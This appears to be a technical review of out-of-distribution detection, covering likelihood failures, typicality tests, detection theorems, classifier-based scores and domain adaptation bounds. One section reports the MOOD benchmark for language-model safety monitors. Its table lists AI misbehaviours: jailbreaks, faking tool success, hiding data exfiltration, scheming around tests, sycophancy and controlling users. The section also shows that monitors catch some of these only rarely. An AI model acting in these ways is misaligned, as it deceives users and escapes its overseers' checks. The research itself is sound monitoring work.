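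Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are common to many kinds of image, rather than what the training images depict. Changing the architecture made the flows learn more about the content. Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to assign low density to particular OOD images, and found that it could do so while still fitting the source well, which shows that good solutions exist even though ordinary training does not find them.

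Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, favour the explanation from volume, and the success of a test they built on it led them to doubt that the failures are evidence of a badly fitted model. The disagreement depends on whether house numbers lie inside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which Zhang and colleagues concede no one can test. Their assumption that house numbers lie outside it seems much more natural, but the same assumption is less convincing for covariate shift. A slightly darker tissue slide from a new hospital could easily have come from a hospital in the training data, and where the supports overlap in this way, even a perfect density is not the best score. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment that treats one trained Glow model as the true source and celebrity photographs as OOD. The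 true density had an AUROC of 0.96, and a second, less accurate model had 0.98.

### Ratios, typicality and reconstruction

One family of fixes uses a second model to guess the missing half of the ratio. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on perturbed copies of the training inputs, so that it learned the background statistics but not the finer structure. Dividing the first model's density by the second's cancels the background statistics they share. According to *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021), Serrà and colleagues blamed the problem on the excessive influence of an image's complexity. They used a general-purpose image compressor as the second model. To see why this could work, suppose the compressor needs 5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 for a house number. Glow's figures of 3.464 and 2.389 are then savings of about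 1.5 and 0.6 bits per dimension, which puts the two sets in the right order.

Each version assumes that OOD inputs resemble whatever the second model describes. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio designed for N(2, 1) scored only 0.079 against N(−2, 1), where that assumption is false. Real failures are probably less extreme, but *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods using perturbed inputs as stand-in outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. The paper proposes a ratio computed from a single model instead.

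Typicality tests still use a single density but flag values that are too high as well as too low. The 2019 test by Nalisnick and colleagues measures how far an input's log-likelihood, or the average for a batch, lies from the average on the training data. It sets the threshold by resampling held-out source inputs. The test catches the all-grey image and the house numbers, whose densities are unusually high. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a variant that measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes as the input changes. For the Gaussian above, this slope equals the distance from the centre, so the all-grey image scores 0 and a typical sample scores about 55.

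These tests assume that OOD inputs have unusual densities, but the choice to check density is somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues point out that one could equally check the average of the 3,072 values, which is close to 0 for almost every sample. The all-grey image is typical by that standard. A typicality test based on density would accept an image in which every value is 1, because it lies 55.4 units from the centre and so has a typical density, even though its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected figure.

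Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection using sequences of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the sequence of 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. They suspect that typicality tests succeed because the tests correct a known error in the models. That is a good reason to use the tests, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work for another model or dataset.

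*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combines several statistics using Fisher's method rather than relying on one. If two independent tests each give a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value is about 0.017. This helps when an input is mildly unusual in several ways, but an input that looks normal on every chosen statistic will still go undetected.

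Reconstruction detectors appear to avoid densities. The developer trains a model to rebuild source inputs from a compressed or noisy version, and the detector treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of unfamiliarity. This assumes that the model will rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (2025) gives an encouraging example, in which generative models located the anomalies that had made a liver segmentation model fail. Knowing where an anomaly is helps a radiologist more than a single score for the whole scan. The choice of error measure also mattered, as the usual mean squared error did worse on abdominal scans than the distance proposed in the paper.

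A more capable model can break the assumption by reconstructing unfamiliar inputs well too. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise, trained on ImageNet. They scored each image by the diffusion loss, which measures the model's error in removing noise and approximates a bound on the log-likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but failed badly on photographs of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

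Developers must also decide how much detail a detector should take into account. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so an accurate model that distinguishes breeds will rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat. A developer who wants to detect other species needs a model of "dog" and "cat" that ignores breeds, but the pictures alone don't show which level of detail is right.

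### What the theorems rule out

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector beats chance against every OOD distribution, even if it knows the source distribution perfectly. A detector reduces each input to a single score, and the proof needs only the mild condition that this score does not identify the input uniquely. An OOD distribution can then produce every score exactly as often as the source does, but favour different inputs among those that share a score. At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of OOD inputs as of source inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

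Their example uses points in the plane whose two coordinates are independent standard normals. Moving each point onto the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, while keeping its distance from the centre, gives the OOD distribution. Density depends only on that distance, so density and typicality detectors both have an AUROC of 0.5. Yet a source point almost never lies exactly on the diagonal, so a detector that checked whether the coordinates were equal would be perfect here, though it would miss other kinds of OOD input.

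The theorem shows that no method can be guaranteed to detect every kind of unfamiliar input, so a claim about a detector needs to specify the OOD distributions it covers. The theorem doesn't show that detectors fail on the inputs people care about.

Whether OOD detection can be learned from source data alone depends on which source and OOD distributions are allowed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable for a collection of source and OOD distribution pairs if some algorithm, trained only on source data, comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as the data grow, at a rate that holds for the whole collection. The paper proves that this is impossible if the collection includes every pair, because the source and OOD distributions may overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks,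 ruling out overlap is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a guarantee about the limit of infinite data is of little practical use. A more useful result is that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from the source in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a universal detector.

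Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They ignore class labels and relax the definition. Uniform learnability means that the developer can say in advance how many examples will be enough for any source in the collection. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still stops eventually with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown source. Their main results are these:

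| Assumption about source and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | No | No |
| Supports are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the source support has bounded width |
| No overlap, and one of the densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the source support has bounded width |
| No overlap, and the source support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
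| No overlap, convex source support, and the source has a density | Yes | No, even with bounded width |

In the second row, every OOD input is more than a distance τ from the source support, so a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the source support. Without the gap, a new input just beside a training example could come from either distribution, and no finite sample is enough to tell which.

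The practical difficulty is the number of examples needed. A square with sides of length 1 contains 100 cells of width 0.1, and a few thousand examples would probably cover the important ones. The corresponding cube in 3,072 dimensions contains 10^3072 cells. Real images occupy only a tiny fraction of them, which is presumably why detectors work at all, but the theorem can't be used to calculate that fraction. The developer also has to know τ and choose coordinates in which the gap exists.

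### Testing a whole batch

These limits mostly apply to detectors that judge one input at a time, which a classifier needs to decide whether to answer. Testing many inputs together is much easier. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its new scanner has changed the images can collect a hundred scans and test them as a group.

Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on source inputs, and a shift raises the average score by 0.5. With a threshold that gives false alarms 1% of the time, the detector catches about 3% of shifted inputs. The average of 25 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the same shift is 2.5 standard deviations, and a test on the average detects 57% of shifted batches. With batches of 100, it detects 99.6%.

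Nalisnick and colleagues found this pattern when they applied their typicality test to Glow. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged, with false alarms on at most 2% of source batches:

| Training set | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

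A batch can also reveal a change that is hard to detect from a single input. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the source points come from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the OOD distribution flips the sign of one coordinate whenever the two have opposite signs. Both coordinates of an OOD point therefore always have the same sign. This is also true of half of all source points, so even the best detector has an AUROC of only 0.75 on one point. But it would be true of every point in a batch of ten source points only about once in a thousand batches.

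Larger batches do not help if the test measures the wrong quantity. PixelCNN trained on clothing gave nearly identical likelihoods to images of clothing and to NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, and the typicality test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches at all three batch sizes. A different test, which also used the model's gradients to compare the batch with the training images, flagged 36% of batches of two and every batch of ten. When Glow was trained on celebrity photographs, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new celebrity photographs was, so no threshold on that distance could have separated the two sets.

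Batch tests are poorly suited to finding a single odd input. If one score in a batch of 25 is 5 standard deviations too high, the average rises by 0.2 standard deviations, and the test described above detects this only about 9% of the time. Testing that input alone would detect it more than 99% of the time.

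## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a trained model's confidence and features

A developer can also protect a classifier by building the detector from the classifier itself, without a second model. The classifier has already learned which details distinguish the classes, so the detector might avoid the mistake of scoring an image by how smooth it is. The detector can use either the classifier's logits and softmax outputs or its representation of the input.

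### Confidence, energy and distance

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

max_k p(k | x)

The detector flags inputs for which the classifier's highest class probability is low, so it is more likely to flag an image given 0.55 for "cow" and 0.45 for "camel" than one given 0.98 for "cow". For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this score distinguished photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse when the new inputs resembled the training data, with an AUROC of 0.75 for newsgroup posts on topics absent from training and 0.61 for blog text given to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspapers.

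The top probability is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise, though, because real digits usually scored even higher. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called this score a hard baseline to beat.

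Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logits f_k(x) before the softmax normalises them:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

If one logit is much larger than the others, the energy is close to minus that logit, so inputs with low energy are treated as familiar. The softmax discards the overall size of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Using energy instead of the top probability reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on house numbers and textures.

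Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the representation z = φ(x) instead. They average the training vectors of each class to get a centre μ_k, and estimate a single covariance matrix Σ for the spread of the vectors around their centres. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

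D²(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by the usual spread in that direction, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. With CIFAR-10 as the source and house numbers as OOD, this distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the maximum softmax probability. Adding features from earlier layers and slightly adjusting each input reduced the FPR95 to 3.6%. But Lee and colleagues tuned that version on a validation set containing 1,000 images from the OOD dataset, and a developer would not have such images for an unforeseen shift.

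A small example shows how the scores differ. Suppose the representation has two features, with averages of (2, 0) for cows and (−2, 0) for camels. The two classes are equally common, and within each class the features are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The best classifier has logits 2z₁ − 2 for "cow" and −2z₁ − 2 for "camel". It does not use the second feature because that feature does not help separate the two classes.

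| Features of the input | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), an average cow | 0.9997 | −2.00 | 0 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0.50 | 1.31 | 4 |
| (2, 3), odd in the second feature | 0.9997 | −2.00 | 36 |
| (8, 0), extreme in the first feature | 1.0000 | −14.00 | 36 |

About one cow in seven lies at least as far from the cow average as the halfway picture does, so the picture is not very unusual. Yet it ranks as the least familiar of the four inputs by both confidence and energy. Neither score distinguishes the third input from an average cow, although its second feature is six standard deviations from the mean, and both rank the fourth input as more familiar than an average cow.

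Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, but in this example the exact log-density contains a further term, −½(z₁² + 4z₂²). The term is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax, and the classifier can minimise its loss without learning it. If the logits included it, the four energies would be 0, 1.31, 18 and 18, and the two strange inputs would stand out. The classification loss therefore doesn't guarantee that energy tracks density in a real network, and how well it does so needs to be tested.

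### Where the labels come in

In their basic form, these detectors need no OOD examples, but they need class labels. Confidence and energy depend on a representation and a head trained with class labels. The Mahalanobis detector uses labels twice, first to train the representation and then to compute the mean training vector for each class.

*SSD* (2021) describes a detector that needs no class labels. The developer first trains the network by contrastive learning, which rewards it for giving similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. The k-means algorithm then groups the source vectors into a chosen number of clusters, which replace the classes. A new input's score is its distance from the nearest cluster.

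*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reports the argument for this approach, which is that a fully supervised model may fail to capture patterns useful for detection. Training a network to tell one photograph of a cat from another rewards it for keeping details that don't help to tell cats from trucks. But the developer's choice of alterations affects which details the network keeps. If the two versions of each picture differ in colour, for example, training rewards the network for ignoring colour, and the detector may miss inputs that are unusual only in colour.

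### Doubt and strangeness are not membership

Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of detector measures whether an input came from the source distribution. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which known label fits, and distance measures how unusual the input's features are. An input can be ambiguous or unusual without being OOD, and some OOD inputs are neither.

Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores can mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them, even though they are as much a part of the source as any other photograph. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also so confident about pictures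 of striped textures that every such score performed close to chance at detecting them.

Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for energy and two similar scores. Li and colleagues found higher rates for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At least 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, passed as familiar. This is less serious than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and many users would want the model to answer.

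Distance-based detection fails when the representation lacks the features that would distinguish a new class from the training classes. This is why the Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance at detecting dogs with the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, even though that network was 95% accurate on those three classes.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both source and OOD images to find out how much information a representation contains. They call this classifier an oracle, because a real detector would not have the OOD examples. The largest model they tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model trained by self-supervision on internet-scale data. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, which they describe as over 5% irreducible error. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features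 that a linear one cannot, and the Mahalanobis distance is non-linear. But the result suggests that large-scale training without labels does not make every new class easy to separate.

Real detectors usually do much worse than the oracle, largely because they have no information about which features to check. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with standard deviation 1, and a new class raises the average of one of them by 3. A detector that checks only that feature has an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 100, and the random variation in the other 99 reduces its AUROC to about 0.67. With 1,000 features, it is about 0.56. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves more generally that for a single normal distribution, the AUROC depends on the size of the shift relative to the covariance and not on its direction.

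Li and colleagues measured this loss by using OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions varied with the OOD dataset, and those that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. A developer with only source data therefore cannot know which directions to keep.

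Combining confidence and feature scores does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues added a normalised confidence score to a normalised Mahalanobis distance. The combined score improved detection of textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or wildlife photographs.

Developers can instead train with example outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the optimum of energy-based training with outliers is equivalent to a classifier that separates the outliers from the source data. Such a classifier addresses whether an input belongs to the source distribution, but only relative to the chosen outliers. In Li and colleagues' tests, a similar method reduced accuracy under covariate shift. They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other",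 but failed on hamsters and mice.

### How useful the detectors are anyway

A detector that doesn't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar can still be useful if unfamiliar inputs tend to lower the model's confidence or have unusual features. In Balachandran's 2026 experiments, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.999 with CIFAR-10 as the source and house numbers as OOD, the same comparison on which Glow failed. On a collection of documents, it scored between 0.86 and 0.97 for five types of document that the model had not seen in training.

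The hardest case was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.514. The best score without labels was 0.57, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples from both groups reached 0.91 on the same features. So the features contained much of the difference between the groups, but the source data gave no indication of what it was.

Flawed benchmarks also cause some poor results. Balachandran found one test that treated memos as OOD even though they were in both the model's training data and the detector's source data. Removing them from both raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.937.

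Larger models and more pre-training also help. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the largest logit had an FPR95 of 80.4% with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that those with better ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detection. But some of the best results came from models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so the "unfamiliar" images were absent only from the last stage of their training.

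Li and colleagues call the use of supervised classifiers for OOD detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their evidence supports this if the goal is to detect any new class without knowing what it might be. But every detector does no better than chance on some OOD distributions, so failures alone can't rule out classifier-based detectors. Users need to know whether a detector fails on the inputs their system will meet, and a score of 0.999 on house numbers gives little assurance that it will work on Mac hardware.

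### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Confidence treats an ambiguous photograph and an unfamiliar one alike, and Bayesian methods seem to offer a way to separate them. They keep a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of settling on one set. A deep ensemble approximates this by training several networks and averaging their predictions. The total doubt, measured by entropy, then splits into two parts:

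entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement between predictions

The average entropy, called aleatoric uncertainty, reflects ambiguity in the input, while the disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, reflects the limits of the training data. If two networks both give "cow" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is one bit and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still one bit, but about 0.92 bits come from disagreement. Researchers hope that unfamiliar inputs will produce the second pattern.

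Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. As the source data grow, the distribution over weights narrows towards a single setting and the disagreement disappears, although OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian linear head on fixed image features, trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary head with a single set of weights, although more source data should not make OOD inputs harder to recognise.

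This argument is weaker for a whole network than for a linear head, because more source data may never single out one rule. In the cow and camel table, the shape rule and the background rule fit equally well however many pictures of the same two kinds the developer adds. A Bayesian method that gave both rules some initial weight would therefore always be uncertain about a cow on sand, where the rules disagree and the training data leave the answer open. It would be confident about a cow-shaped statue on grass, because both rules classify it as a cow. Disagreement between rules therefore cannot reveal a new class when every rule gives the same wrong answer.

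In practice, the networks in an ensemble may also be too similar to give different outputs. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained five safety classifiers for language-model conversations and used the highest of their scores. The classifiers' outputs were highly correlated, and the ensemble caught 37.1% of unsafe conversations, compared with 38.8% for a single classifier.

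### Unfamiliar failures in language models

That experiment was part of MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark released in May 2026. Companies often run a safety classifier, or guard model, that reads conversations between a language model and its users and flags harmful ones. Guard models are trained on known kinds of harm, so they may miss a new kind. MOOD tests whether an OOD detector can catch harmful conversations that guard models miss.

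Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a type of failure the data did not cover. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, holding out seven types of failure for testing. The general text used to train the underlying language models may still have included such failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as misbehaviour mainly in later training.

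They added two detectors to the guard model. One measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation and the safe training conversations, using the guard model's final-layer activations. The other is a likelihood-based detector, which uses a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations to compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. The combined score is a weighted sum:

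S_combined = S_guard + λ S_OOD

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, and used no examples of the seven new failures to set it. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall, or the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters:

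| Test set | What goes wrong | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Harms like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | A specially designed prompt gets past the safety training | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent function worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | The assistant conceals actions such as sending out private data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
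| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | The assistant recognises a test and plans around it for malicious ends | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | The assistant tries to control what the user does | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | | 38.8% | 45.7% |

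The abstract reports this as a rise from 39% to 45%, and an appendix gives 44.8% for the combination. The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new failure types alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Nearly all of the gain comes from four types, and the monitor still misses almost every case of the other three.

Feng and colleagues explain some of these misses by noting that perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation. A few odd words about a failed function call therefore have little effect on it, whereas sycophantic replies are full of improbable flattery. The activations may also lack distinctions that the guard model did not need in training, just as the image classifier's features did not distinguish dogs from cats. Even so, when used without the perplexity detector, the Mahalanobis detector worked better with the guard model's activations than with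 those of the original language model (44.8% against 39.4%). Training on a narrow task can evidently make features either more or less useful for detection.

Larger guard models also did better, but adding detectors sometimes helped more than adding parameters. Among the Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors had a recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But with the largest Gemma model, the two detectors together raised recall by only 0.4 percentage points.

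An OOD detector also flags unfamiliar inputs that are harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, though it flagged fewer than 2% of the conversations with insecure code. The detector correctly identified the Swahili as unfamiliar, but for a safety monitor these flags were false alarms. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering recall.

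The 1% false-alarm rate in the main comparison applies only to familiar conversations. If one safe conversation in a hundred were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the monitor with both detectors would raise false alarms on about 2% of all safe conversations. Feng and colleagues found that when they lowered the guard model's threshold to allow false alarms on 2% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone had a recall of 44.1%, almost as high as the combination's. The advantage of adding detectors therefore depends on how often safe but unfamiliar conversations occur and how quickly someone checks them and adds them to the training data.

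## What unlabelled inputs can reveal about the right labels

Labelling flagged inputs takes time and money, so developers would like to correct a model using unlabelled inputs alone. In the cow and camel example, 10,000 unlabelled pictures of cows on sand did not help decide between the shape rule and the background rule. The same argument applies to any two-class problem where the source and target supports do not overlap and nothing restricts the labelling rule on the target inputs.

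### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces tissue patches unlike any in the training data. Imagine two worlds in which the developer has the same labelled patches from the old scanners and the same unlabelled patches from the new one. In world A, some rule f gives the right label for each new patch, and in world B the right label is always the opposite of the one f gives.

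Let h be the classifier that the developer's method produces. For every new patch, h gives either the label that is right in world A or the one that is right in world B, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to one:

R_A(h) + R_B(h) = 1

The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier in both, or the same distribution over classifiers if it makes random choices. Its accuracy on the new patches therefore averages 50% over the two worlds. More unlabelled patches or a larger network would not change this. With k classes, shifting every label cyclically by 0 to k − 1 places gives k worlds, and the average accuracy is 1/k.

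*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) bases its proofs on pairs of worlds like these. In both worlds, the source and target have no patches in common. No patch can therefore change its label between them, so covariate shift holds in both worlds and assuming it rules out neither. For the same reason, a perfect detector exists in both.

World B is medically absurd, because a new scanner doesn't turn a tumour into normal tissue. Pathologists know this from studying tumours and scanners, but the two sets of patches don't contain that information. The proof still allows many methods to work in practice, provided they add an assumption that excludes world B.

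Overlapping supports are one way to exclude it. If the source covers 80% of the target inputs well, and covariate shift holds, the source labels can determine the right answers for those inputs. The two worlds can then differ only on the other 20%, and the best possible average accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

Both the supports and the samples have to overlap. If one source patch in a million has a certain appearance, a training set of 302,436 patches has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. If no input appears in both, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift.

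The other way is to restrict the labelling rule. Suppose the source contains blood pressure readings up to 160 and the label changes to "hypertension" at 140. If the developer knows that there is only one threshold, a reading of 180 must also count as hypertension, even though the training data contain no reading that high. The labelled data and the restriction already determine this label, so unlabelled readings add nothing. They help only when an assumption connects the labels to the distribution of the inputs.

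### The error of the best joint rule

Learning theory usually restricts the rules by choosing a class H, such as all the linear heads that could sit on a given representation. For two-class problems, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound on the target error of every rule h in the class:

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the source and target distribute the inputs on which two rules in H disagree:

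d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_source(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_target(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |

The last term is the error of the best joint rule, meaning the rule h\* with the lowest total error on the source and target:

λ = min over h in H of [ R_source(h) + R_target(h) ]

The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong about a target input, either h\* is also wrong about it or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, the rates of disagreement on the source and the target differ by at most ½ d. Two rules can disagree about a source input only if one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 8% and λ is 3%, the target error is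 at most 16%.

The developer can measure the source error with labelled source data. Estimating d takes only unlabelled inputs from both distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier gets 10% of the source inputs and 10% of the target inputs wrong, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and if it does no better than chance, the estimate is 0. (Strictly, the search should cover every region on which two rules in H could disagree. Finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, so practical estimates are approximate.)

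This classifier is in effect an OOD detector that has seen the target inputs. The guarantee weakens as detection gets easier. When d is 1.6, the bound allows a target error of more than 80%, even if the model is accurate on the new inputs.

The full bound also has a term for sampling error, which can be very large. For a rule with a single threshold, this term adds 0.19 to the bound at 95% confidence when there are 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For a two-class linear head on 512 features, reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 29 million inputs from each. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what adaptation depends on than for predicting error rates.

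No amount of unlabelled data can provide an estimate of λ. This matters because λ can be large even when the source error and the divergence are small. Suppose a street has 1,000 odd-numbered houses on the shaded side and 1,000 even-numbered houses on the sunny side. The labelled source data are the odd houses, the target is the even houses, and H contains only rules that compare the house number with one threshold. Any stretch of the street has almost the same number of odd and even houses, so half the divergence is only 0.001. The rule "always shaded" has no source error but is wrong about every house in the target. The bound still holds because λ is 0.999.

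Covariate shift holds on this street too, since no house changes sides. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use a similar arrangement of odd and even points in their impossibility theorems, which deal with three assumptions:

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee low target error? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

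For each of the two failing pairs, they construct a source distribution and unlabelled target inputs. For any learning method and any number of examples, some labelling rule then satisfies both assumptions in the pair but gives the method a target error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half. They conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant", because it can't replace either of the other two assumptions and adds nothing when both of those hold.

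*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats the statement by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues that a small divergence and a small λ are both necessary, in the sense that dropping either from this set of three assumptions loses the guarantee. Adaptation can still succeed without the guarantee, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example in which it does despite a large divergence.

### Matched features with the wrong answers

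A developer can't measure λ without target labels, but could train a representation that makes the bound's other two terms small, so that source and target inputs have the same distribution of features and a head on those features has a low source error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) write in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this idea underlies much of the recent work on adaptation, but they give an example in which it fails completely.

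The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 below 1.5. A rule that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. Now the representation adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input:

| Input | Comes from | Right label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
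| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75 |

Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But every feature value has one label in the source and the other in the target, so a head with no source error misclassifies every target input. The representation has raised λ from 0 to 1, and neither the source error nor the divergence reflects this increase.

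A different representation, one that replaced each target input x with 2 − x, would have matched the features just as well, and a head trained on the source would have labelled every target input correctly. The unlabelled data cannot be used to choose between the two alignments, because both produce exactly the same distribution of features.

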